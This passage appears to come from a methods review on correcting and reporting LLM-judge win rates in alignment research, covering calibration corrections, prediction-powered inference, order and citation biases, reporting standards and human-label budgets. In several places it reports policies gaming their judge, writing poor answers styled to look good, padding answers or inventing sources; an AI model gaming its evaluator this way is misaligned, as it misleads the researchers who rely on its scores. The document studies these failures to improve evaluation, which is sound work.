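Suppose the judge in the first example scores 805 test comparisons, and the author has a separate calibration set with 100 comparisons of each kind. The uncorrected win rate of 60% has a standard error of 1.7 points. The corrected rate of 50% has a standard error of 5.4 points, so its 95% interval runs from about 39% to 61%. Even with unlimited test comparisons, this standard error would fall only to 4.6 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the calibration set.

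Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with these error rates, using 1,000 test items and another 200 for calibration. The corrected interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while the uncorrected interval almost never did, except at a few values of the true rate.

They also give an example in which about 200 calibration items narrow the interval to less than 10 points. But the observed rate in that example is 30%, which corrects to zero, so the interval can extend in only one direction. For a corrected rate of 50%, the formula requires about 640 items. On real votes from Chatbot Arena, the correction reduced bias for all six models they tested, but the intervals averaged 18 to 27 points wide, so few claimed alignment gains would be distinguishable from no gain.

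An author could instead ignore the judge and treat the calibration labels as a small human evaluation. If those 200 comparisons were a random sample, the human win rate would have a standard error of 3.5 points, smaller than the 5.4 points after correction. Lee and colleagues calculated that, for a true win rate of 50% and equal error rates, using the judge with this formula is worthwhile only if sensitivity and specificity both exceed about 85%, even with unlimited judge verdicts. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval.

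### When the judge's errors differ between models

Collecting calibration labels for every model is expensive, so an author may want to estimate a judge's error rates once and reuse them across models. Doing so can make a false gain look larger. Suppose a judge marks answers one at a time as acceptable or unacceptable. Its sensitivity is the share of acceptable answers it accepts, and its specificity is the share of unacceptable answers it rejects. Suppose also that the policy and the baseline both write acceptable answers half the time, but the judge rejects fewer of the policy's unacceptable answers.

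| | Baseline | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Truly acceptable | 50% | 50% |
| Sensitivity | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Specificity | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Judge's acceptance rate | 55% | 60% |
| Corrected with the baseline's error rates | 50% | 57.1% |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 50% | 50% |

The judge reports a gain of 5 points where there is none, and the shared correction raises it to 7.1. When both models share the same error rates, $q_0$ cancels out of the difference and leaves

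$$\text{corrected gap} = \frac{\text{observed gap}}{J}$$

For any imperfect judge that does better than chance, *J* lies between 0 and 1, so a shared correction can only enlarge the observed gap. It cannot remove a false gain or reverse a gap that has the wrong sign.

Training can lower the judge's specificity by teaching a policy to write bad answers that look good, as happened when Su's policy learned to add headings and bullet points. Lee and colleagues recommend their correction partly because it stays unbiased when the calibration and test sets have different shares of good answers. That advantage depends on the judge's error rates for good and bad answers staying the same, and training may change them.

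A judge that usually agrees with people can still get a model's score badly wrong. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge with 80% agreement can misstate a model's score by up to 20 points in either direction. If this agreement rate is all we know about the judge, two models must differ by more than 40 points to guarantee the right ranking.

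### Pairwise win rates

In a pairwise comparison, differential error appears as a difference between sensitivity and specificity. The correction accounts for this difference if the calibration set compares answers from the same policy and baseline as the win rate being corrected. The correction can fail if the error rates come from an earlier version of the policy or from a public dataset.

Suppose an author reads that a judge agrees with people 80% of the time and uses 0.8 for both rates. The judge's real rates for this policy are 0.9 and 0.7, and the true win rate is again 50%. The correction turns the observed 60% into (0.6 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.6, or 66.7%, which is about 17 points too high, while the uncorrected rate was 10 points too high.

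A dataset of pairs from many models is especially unlikely to reveal the problem. If its creators randomly chose which answer to call A, the judge will recognise A's wins about as often as B's, even if it strongly favours one model's style. The author therefore needs labels that record which answer came from the policy.

An author who compares two policies with the same baseline also needs to calibrate the judge separately for each policy. Otherwise, the author divides the gap between the two win rates by a shared *J*, as in the table above.

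### Shared calibration on real answers

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested shared calibration on answers from two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, so the correct answers were known. Judges read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct option. A random third of the questions was used for calibration. With Mistral Large as the judge, the table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

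| Method | Mathematics (true gap +0.3) | Biology (true gap +4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Correction with Qwen's error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Correction with each model's own rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |

In biology, Gemma was slightly better, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval far from zero. The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma (*J* of 0.09) than Qwen (0.38). Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful, even with twice as many labels. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, produced the same pattern.

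The mathematics result is more worrying for authors with small gains, because the warning signs were weaker. The two models were almost tied and the interval for the difference in *J* included zero, but the shared correction still produced a significant gap. Fiedler concludes that an interval containing zero is necessary but not sufficient for sharing calibration.

This check also needs large samples. For even about a 50% chance of detecting the difference between specificities of 0.8 and 0.7 in the earlier example, people would need roughly 140 unacceptable answers from each model. If half of each model's answers are unacceptable, they would have to label about 280 answers per model.

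A judge's errors sometimes cancel by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large's verdicts put the two models' accuracy at 72% and 70%, when the true figures were 33% and 31%. The estimated gap was almost exactly right, so checking only the gap would not have revealed how inaccurate the judge was, or how easily its errors could stop cancelling with the next policy.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another approach avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. In prediction-powered inference, the author measures the judge's average error on a random sample of the comparisons of interest and subtracts it from the win rate on the rest:

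$$\hat\theta = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{judge}_i}_{\text{judge-only comparisons}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (\text{human}_j - \text{judge}_j)}_{\text{comparisons with both labels}}$$

Each verdict counts as 1 if it favours the policy and 0 if it favours the baseline. Suppose the judge gives the policy a win rate of 60% on comparisons that people have not labelled. On the labelled sample, the judge's win rate is 61% and the human one is 52%. The judge overstates the win rate by 9 points on that sample, so the corrected rate is 60 − 9 = 51%. This correction works whatever the judge's biases are, provided the labelled comparisons are a random sample from the same policy and baseline.

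If the judge is poor, subtracting the full error can add more noise than it removes. A refined version, PPI++, weights the judge's verdicts by how closely they track people's. If the two are unrelated, the weight falls to zero and the estimate uses only the human labels. The table compares the methods for the judge with rates of 0.9 and 0.7, 200 human labels, 805 further judge verdicts and a true win rate of 50%.

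| Method | Approximate standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | 3.5 |
| Correction with sensitivity and specificity | 5.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference, unweighted | 3.5 |
| Prediction-powered inference, weighted | 3.0 |

The weighted version also did best in Fiedler's tests. With the same number of labels as the shared correction, it estimated the mathematics gap at −0.9 points, with an interval from −8.4 to 5.9. In biology it got the direction right but estimated the gap at 14.9 points, when the true value was 4.8, just outside its interval. Fiedler used a single random split of the questions, so an unlucky calibration sample may explain part of the error.

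### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on how much any unbiased method of this kind can gain from a judge's pass-or-fail verdicts. If ρ is the correlation between human and judge verdicts, then adding judge verdicts, however many, can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

The judge with rates of 0.9 and 0.7 has a ρ² of 0.375 when the true win rate is 50%, so 200 human labels could be worth at most 320. The judge in the kappa example has 78% agreement but a ρ² of 0.02, so 200 labels would be worth only 204.

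Their best-known result is that using a judge cannot cut the number of human labels needed by more than half when the evaluated model is at least as capable as the judge. Precisely, this holds when the judge's agreement with the truth is at least 50% and no higher than the model's true score. Comparing agreement with score is a reasonable way to compare capability on questions with right answers, where the score is the model's accuracy.

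Win rates often don't meet the theorem's condition. If the judge agrees with people 80% of the time, the theorem applies to a policy that truly wins 85% of comparisons, but not to one that wins 52%. The general limit still applies to close contests. When the true win rate is 50% and the judge's error rates are equal, the judge must agree with people more than 85% of the time to save over half the labels. With 80% agreement, it can save at most 36%.

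Savings in practice were usually smaller. When GPT-4 judged the six models in MT-Bench, the best possible multiplier approached two for some models but never reached it. On MMLU, it exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts increased the savings somewhat. Dorner and colleagues note that savings can be larger when judging an answer is much easier than producing it.

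### Planning the human sample

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) uses the same idea to choose the sample size in advance. Its design has two stages: the judge rates every item, then people rate a random subset. The estimator is "doubly robust", meaning it is valid if either the prediction of human ratings or the assumed chance of selecting each item is correct. Because the evaluator sets the selection chances and so knows them, a bad judge makes the result less precise but does not bias it.

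Suppose the author wants the precision of *n\** human labels and the judge rates *N* items. If *R*² is the squared correlation between human ratings and the predictions based on the judge, Kim's formula gives the number of human labels as

$$n = \frac{N(1-R^2)}{N/n^* - R^2}$$

With an *R*² of 0.70 and 2,000 judge ratings, 65 human labels give the same precision as 200 human labels alone. Adding more judge ratings cannot reduce the number of human labels needed below 60.

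An *R*² of 0.70 is optimistic for close comparisons. At a win rate of 50%, it would require the judge to agree with human labels about 92% of the time, and 80% agreement gives an *R*² of only 0.36. With that lower *R*² and judge labels on all 805 AlpacaEval questions, an author needs 141 human labels to match the precision of 200 human labels used alone. Reducing the standard error to 2.5 points, which would put a win rate of 55% two standard errors above 50%, would take about 312 human labels.

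If the judge is more reliable on some kinds of question than others, having people label more of the questions where it is unreliable can reduce the number of labels needed, though by at most 13% in the cases Kim tried. The estimate of *R*² has to come from a pilot study, and an overestimate will leave the author with too few labels.

### Limiting the judge's possible error rates

When human labels are scarce, an author can accept a little bias to reduce noise. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but keeps the error rates within limits drawn from the human-labelled data. This reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that did not divide the data into groups. A version with separate limits for different levels of judge confidence reduced it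 by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when there were few labels.

The limits on the judge's error rates are 75% intervals, so each has roughly a one-in-four chance of excluding the true rate. That may be acceptable for estimating how often a system fails, but a small bias matters more when the claimed gain is small. Using limits taken from another model would also bring back the risks of shared calibration.

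Limits on the error rates also provide a simple stress test. Suppose the observed win rate is 60%, and the human labels suggest a sensitivity between 0.85 and 0.95 and a specificity between 0.65 and 0.80. The corrected win rate could then be anywhere from 42% to 62%, before allowing for noise in the test set, so the judge's verdicts would not establish a gain.

*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that helps choose which items people should label to measure the judge's agreement with them. The paper reports that the method needed about a third fewer labels than random selection. Because the items are not chosen at random, their labels are unsuitable for the simple form of prediction-powered inference described above.

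### Repeat noise

A judge may give different verdicts on the same pair of answers. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict on that pair. The disagreement was concentrated in a minority of pairs, and the median across pairs was only 4% to 6%. At the most predictable setting, the average fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

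These rates may be higher than usual because Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality. The order of the answers also varied between repeats, which may have caused some of the changes. Yagubyan found that a majority vote needed 11 repeats to match the 50-repeat verdict 95% of the time.

That recommendation matters more for individual verdicts than for a win rate, where random changes in opposite directions largely cancel. With an average flip rate of 13.6%, rerunning the judge on 805 questions would typically move the win rate by less than 2 points. The usual standard error already includes this noise.

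Changing the prompt may do more damage. When Yagubyan reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases, so error rates measured with one prompt may not apply to another. The author should use the same prompt, settings, number of repeats and treatment of answer order for the calibration and test sets.

### Answer order

Order effects can create differential error if the policy's answer always appears in the same position. Suppose a judge picks the first answer in 30% of comparisons regardless of quality and agrees with people in the other 70%. A policy only as good as its baseline would have a win rate of 65% if its answers always came first. Randomising the order, or judging each pair in both orders and counting a changed verdict as a tie, would return the win rate to 50%.

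Yagubyan reports that GPT-4o-mini preferred answer A on 72% of the pairs and interprets this as a bias towards the first position. But GPT-4o-mini wrote every answer A and GPT-4o wrote every answer B, so self-preference could also explain the result. Telling the two biases apart would require answers from unrelated models.

Newer judges still change their verdicts when the answers swap places. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could predict these changes from the internal activity of four judges before they gave a verdict. This could help identify unreliable comparisons, but only for judges whose internal activity is accessible.

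### When removing bias creates ties

Counting changed verdicts as ties removes the order effect but also makes a real gain look smaller. If people preferred the policy in 60% of comparisons, the win rate from the judge with the 30% order bias would be 57%.

Instructions that tell a judge to ignore a bias can have a similar drawback. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) studied judges' preference for answers with source labels and citations. Given two answers with the same content, GPT-5.5 chose the one with citations 85.8% of the time on one set of questions. Stricter instructions suppressed this preference.

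They then tested 100 pairs in which both answers reached the right conclusion, but the answer that included citations omitted or weakened a necessary step. Two people independently preferred the complete answer in 91 of the pairs. When told to put correctness first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the complete answer 71.5% of the time and called the rest ties. Under the strictest instructions, which required ties, GPT-5.5 chose it 2% of the time. The judges still recognised clearly wrong answers at least 93% of the time, so a test with only obvious errors would have missed the problem.

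Splitting the task into two steps restored most of the lost distinctions. The first call removed the citations and recorded each answer's reasoning, including any gaps, and the second compared the two records. The three commercial judges then chose the complete answer in 97% to 100% of comparisons, at more than five times the cost. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the first call does some of the judging, because it notes what is missing.

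The judge's ties pull the win rate towards 50% if they are equally common among the policy's true wins and true losses, but they can create a false gain if they are not. Suppose people prefer the policy in 50 of 100 comparisons and the baseline in the other 50. The judge recognises 45 of the policy's wins but only 25 of the baseline's, and calls the remaining 30 comparisons ties. With each tie counted as half a win, the win rate is (45 + 15) / 100, or 60%, even though the judge never chose the worse answer. Prediction-powered inference can correct for this if people's ties are also counted as half a win, because it needs only the average difference between people's scores and the judge's.

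## What to require before a win rate counts as evidence

Researchers have proposed several standards for reporting results from model judges. Four of them agree on the basics, but none fully covers the usual case in alignment research, where training has shaped the policy to suit a judge.

### Four published standards

Yang and colleagues end their review of text-generation papers with a short checklist. They want authors to name the quality each metric measures and to compare the judge with people on each quality separately. Human experts should provide the main evidence for any quality that is sensitive or on which the judge's ratings agree poorly with people's.

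Fiedler's list is about statistics. Authors should report whether they corrected the judge's verdicts, how many human labels they used, and whether they estimated the judge's error rates separately for each model. They should also publish those rates with confidence intervals. If the figures look bad, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than choosing the most favourable estimate.

MedJUDGE, a healthcare framework by Li and colleagues, has stricter requirements for uses that pose more risk to patients. Tier A covers research and teaching, Tier B covers work that a clinician checks before use, and Tier C covers systems that directly influence care. Judges in every tier must pass three tests. Their scores must vary by less than 5% both when the order of the answers changes and when the scoring scale changes, and the correlation between score and length must be below 0.2. Li and colleagues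 describe these pass marks as starting points that still need validation.

Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, reviews research on getting web pages cited in AI-written search answers, a field which also uses model judges to measure improvement. Martinez sets six conditions. Researchers should choose a judge from a different model family than the generator, hide from it which version is which, and randomise the order of the versions. They should also validate each quality on a human sample, publish the judge's error rates and patterns of disagreement, and keep at least one measure that needs no judge, such as clicks.

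| Standard | Human evidence | Judge from a different family | Pass marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | For each quality, from a public benchmark or new labels | Not covered | None |
| Fiedler | Calibration labels, normally for each model | Not covered | None |
| MedJUDGE | Expert panel, broader at higher risk | Preferred in Tier A, required in Tiers B and C | Yes |
| Martinez | For each quality, from a sample covering all categories | Required | None |

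All four treat a judge's score as a measurement that needs checking against outside evidence. They differ most on what to do after a poor result. MedJUDGE rules out any judge that fails its basic tests, while Fiedler would let the author continue with a weaker claim.

MedJUDGE's tiers depend on the harm an error could do to patients, so they do not fit claims about research results. Most alignment papers would fall into Tier A, which does not require authors to report combined judge error until it reaches 30%. In an earlier example, a judge that was wrong only 20% of the time gave a 60% win rate to a policy no better than its baseline.

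### What the standards miss about trained policies

Yang and colleagues have no item on links between the judge and the policy's training. They also accept validation on a public benchmark, but after training, the policy may write answers unlike any in that benchmark.

Fiedler acknowledges that the recommended diagnostics would not detect a mismatch between the calibration answers and the test answers, such as when the labels come from an early checkpoint of the policy.

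Li and colleagues warn that training can reinforce errors that the judge and policy share, and that a policy can learn to exploit superficial features. They describe their safeguards as partial. One safeguard is to rescore a fixed set of cases regularly and investigate if the scores move by more than 5%. This would detect a change in the judge but miss reward hacking, because the judge would still score the old cases correctly while overrating the policy's new answers.

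Like *CoEval*'s, Martinez's rule about model families ignores the models that supplied the policy's training data. The requirement for a measure without a judge protects better, because a policy cannot raise its score on an answer key by appealing to a judge's preferences.

*LLJ Cards*, a set of 45 questions for authors who use model judges, comes closer to exposing circularity. One question is whether the judge is used for data, training or evaluation, so an author who ticks more than one box discloses a possible problem. The set has no question about whether a related model supplied the policy's training data.

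A standard for alignment claims therefore also needs the provenance check on training data, a held-out judge that scores checkpoints throughout training, and human labels on answers from the final policy and its baseline.

### Rules at conferences and journals

ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for several major language research conferences, now lists "LLM-only evaluation without validation" as a common problem in papers. Reviewers should consider whether authors have validated the model judge sufficiently for the context. The guidelines don't define "sufficiently", and they allow exceptions that authors can justify.

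Other items on the list also apply to win rates. Reviewers should look for missing significance tests, results picked from an unknown number of attempts, and broad conclusions from benchmarks that nobody has validated for the concept in question. They may also challenge a method that authors defend only by pointing to earlier papers, so saying that everyone uses AlpacaEval is a weak defence.

The same guidelines limit what reviewers can demand. A paper needs enough evidence for the claim it makes, and reviewers should treat further experiments as suggestions. An author who claims only that a particular judge preferred the policy does not need a human study.

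NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has broader rules for its evaluation and dataset papers. Its *2026 Evaluations & Datasets Track Call for Papers* (2026) requires authors to explain what claims their contribution supports, under what assumptions and with what limitations. Its *Evaluations & Datasets 2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026) direct reviewers to consider those claims but contain no specific rule on model judges. A paper about a new training method would normally go to the main track instead.

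Many journals now require reporting checklists, according to *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026). One example is TRIPOD-LLM, which has separate items for different study designs and tasks. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a reporting format that includes the judge's model, prompt and settings, and how authors tested the judge against independent evidence. Such checklists make weak evidence easier to spot, but completing one does not make the evidence stronger, because a circular evaluation is still circular when every detail is disclosed.

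### Matching the wording to the evidence

The table gives the strongest wording that each kind of evidence supports. It assumes a direct comparison between the policy and its starting model. If both are instead compared with a third model, as on AlpacaEval 2, the author needs an interval for the difference between their win rates, and it should lie above zero.

| Evidence | Strongest wording |
|---|---|
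| One judge's win rate, with its interval above 50% | "Preferred by this judge on this benchmark" |
| The same result from judges chosen in advance, with no part in training and no known link to its data | "Preferred by held-out judges on this benchmark" |
| A win rate corrected with human labels for this policy and baseline, with its interval above 50% | "Preferred by people on these tasks, as estimated from human and model verdicts" |
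| Blind human comparisons, with their interval above 50% | "Preferred by people on these tasks" |
| Human preference, plus tests of every quality in a stated definition of alignment | "Better aligned, as defined here" |

Adding questions narrows the interval but does not justify stronger wording. A judge's verdicts on 10,000 questions still describe that judge's preferences.

Human checks on a judge also have to be independent of it. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five annotators read a judge's scores and reasoning for ten research reports, marked each score as reasonable or unreasonable, and accepted 97.5% of the scores. As in *DyMT-ESB*, this does not measure independent agreement, because the annotators had already seen the judge's reasoning.

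*SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models follow research-integrity rules, describes a stronger check. Three people independently labelled 1,000 responses, 200 for each of five ways of framing a request. Two model judges matched the human majority on about 91% of them, with the lowest agreement on covert requests. The two judges agreed with each other on 96% of the full set of responses.

### What "better aligned" needs beyond preference

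*LLJ Cards* uses a framework from the social sciences that separates a concept, the indicators that measure it and the resulting scores. A win rate is a score, so before interpreting it as alignment, an author must say what aligned behaviour would look like, whose values that definition reflects, and what the chosen indicators leave out.

Suppose an author defines alignment as being helpful, avoiding false statements and refusing dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones. Human preferences on everyday questions can measure helpfulness. The author would also need questions with fact-checked answers to measure false statements, and a set of dangerous requests and a set of harmless ones to measure refusal errors. A policy that people preferred to the baseline 60% of the time would still be less safe if it complied with twice as many dangerous requests.

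Preference ratings may not reflect such changes because raters often cannot check the answers they compare. They may also like an answer that flatters them, or one that helps them at someone else's expense. In Eshuijs and colleagues' work, for instance, simulated users rewarded policies for responses that could harm the users themselves.

In a study that Kim cites, agreement between experts and a model ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of empathic communication alone. An author should therefore test each part of the definition, report any that got worse, and avoid the phrase "better aligned" if an important part got worse.

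### How many human comparisons

The number of human comparisons depends on the size of the gain the author hopes to detect. Statisticians usually plan for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the gain is real. For a true human win rate *p* and the usual 5% significance level, the number of comparisons is approximately

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

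| True human win rate | Untied comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 58% | 300 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 70% | 47 |

These figures exclude ties. If people call a fifth of the pairs ties, the author needs about 975 comparisons to get 780 untied ones. Each comparison should use a different question, since extra votes on the same question do not add to the count.

If only two people supply all 780 verdicts, the result may reflect their tastes. Li and colleagues suggest adding experts until each new one changes the agreement statistic by less than 0.05. Authors should also fix the number of comparisons in advance, because checking the result repeatedly and stopping when it becomes significant makes a false gain more likely.

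### Auditing a hypothetical paper

Suppose a paper claims that DPO made a policy "better aligned with human preferences". A model judge preferred the policy to its starting model in 58% of 805 comparisons, with a 95% interval of about 55% to 61%. The preference labels for training came from another model in the judge's family. People also compared a random 300 of the same pairs without seeing the judge's verdicts or which model wrote each answer. They declared no ties and preferred the policy in 52% of the pairs, with an interval of about 46% to 58%.

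The judge's interval lies well above 50%, so its preference is unlikely to be sampling noise. But given the family link, the policy may have learned preferences specific to that model family. In the preference leakage experiments, judges that had ranked the training pairs for DPO had an average leakage score of about 5%, equivalent to a gap of roughly five points between two judges. A similar effect could account for much of this policy's eight-point lead, though its size here is unknown. Without a held-out judge, the results do not support the second wording in the table.

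The human result does not establish a gain either, because it is consistent with people liking the policy slightly less than the starting model or moderately more. The study was still large enough to be informative, since its 300 comparisons gave it about an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 58%.

The overlap between the two intervals is not enough to conclude that the judge and people agree. Because both assessed the same 300 pairs, a better test compares their verdicts on each pair. Suppose their verdicts were as follows.

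| | Judge prefers policy | Judge prefers baseline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People prefer policy | 135 | 21 | 156 |
| People prefer baseline | 39 | 105 | 144 |
| Total | 174 | 126 | 300 |

The judge overstated the win rate by 6 points, with an interval of about 1 to 11, even though it agreed with people on 80% of the pairs, a figure that many papers would present as validation. It missed the policy's win in 13% of the cases where people preferred the policy, and counted a win for the policy in 27% of the cases where people preferred the baseline. If the judge's win rate on the other 505 pairs was also 58%, weighted prediction-powered inference gives a corrected rate of 52%, with an interval of about 47% to 57%.

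The results support only a narrow claim: "A judge related to the model that labelled our training data preferred the policy in 58% of comparisons. People preferred it in 52% (46–58%), which does not establish a gain." The abstract should report both results, since the first alone would mislead.

They also cannot claim that the policy is no better. For that, they would have needed to choose in advance the smallest gain that matters, as Martinez recommends, and then show that the interval excludes it. If they had chosen 5 points, a win rate of 55%, an interval with an upper limit of 58% would not exclude it. Detecting a true rate of 52% would take about 4,900 comparisons, and they might reasonably decide that a gain that small is not worth the expense.

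### Cost, speed and small research groups

Only the final policy and the main comparison need a human study, which limits the cost. AlpacaFarm's prices imply about 30 cents per crowd worker's judgment, so 190 comparisons would cost under $60 and 780 would cost around $235. Current rates may be higher, and experts cost far more. If a specialist charges $100 an hour and needs five minutes per comparison, 190 comparisons would cost about $1,600 and 780 would cost $6,500, which is a serious expense for some groups.

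Each new version of the policy also needs new human labels, but a published claim is about one fixed version, and the evidence for that version remains valid. If a paper includes the answers along with the human verdicts, others can test new judges on them without collecting more labels. A company that updates a model every week could use model judges for routine updates and human raters before major releases.

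The concern about small groups is harder to dismiss, especially for languages with few annotators. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used model judges in these settings and finds a tendency to trust the judges too much. It also cites evidence that judges are particularly inconsistent in languages with little training data. Exempting such work from human checks would remove the checks where judges are least reliable.

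It is fairer to restrict the wording of the claim than to refuse publication. A group that cannot pay for human comparisons can still publish its method and report that a named judge preferred the policy. It can also choose tasks with known answers. Two papers found in the multilingual search avoided model judges, one because of self-preference and the other because of the judges' low reliability in such languages.

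Defenders of model judges also argue that these judges are good enough for much everyday research. This is largely right for screening. If a judge helps choose five promising policies from fifty, a later human study can catch policies the judge overrated, but not good ones it left out.

Researchers need more caution with ablations, which remove one part of a method at a time to see what it contributes. The versions are often nearly tied, and Fiedler's mathematics results show that judge error can then produce a significant difference where almost none exists. Researchers can report that a change lowered the judge's score, but should not conclude that it made the policy less aligned. On checkable tasks, they should grade answers with a program or answer key wherever possible, and use a judge only to recognise differently worded versions of the same answer.

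### A minimum standard for a small budget

An author who can afford about 250 human judgments should take these steps:

1. Before seeing any results, fix the final checkpoint or the rule for choosing it, the baseline, the questions, the judge's prompt and the smallest gain worth claiming.
2. List the models that supplied training data or scores, and choose a judge with no known link to them. If none is available, state the link beside the win rate.
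3. Run the judge in both orders on every question, and report the win rate with its interval.
4. Draw 200 questions at random and collect one blind human verdict on each, from as many suitable people as possible. Get a second verdict on 50 of them to measure how often people agree.
5. Publish the two-by-two table of human and judge verdicts, along with the answers.
6. Choose the wording from the evidence table, even if the result is disappointing.

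At the AlpacaFarm rate, the human judgments would cost about $75. With 200 untied verdicts, the author has about an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 60%. If the model judge's verdicts match human verdicts about 80% of the time, adding its verdicts on all 805 AlpacaEval questions gives the author the same chance of detecting a true win rate of about 58.5%.

An author who can collect only 50 human verdicts should still collect them. Fifty verdicts are enough to reliably detect only a very large gain, with a true win rate of about 70%, so the claim will usually have to remain "preferred by this judge". But reading 50 pairs of answers is often enough to notice that a policy has started padding its answers or inventing sources.
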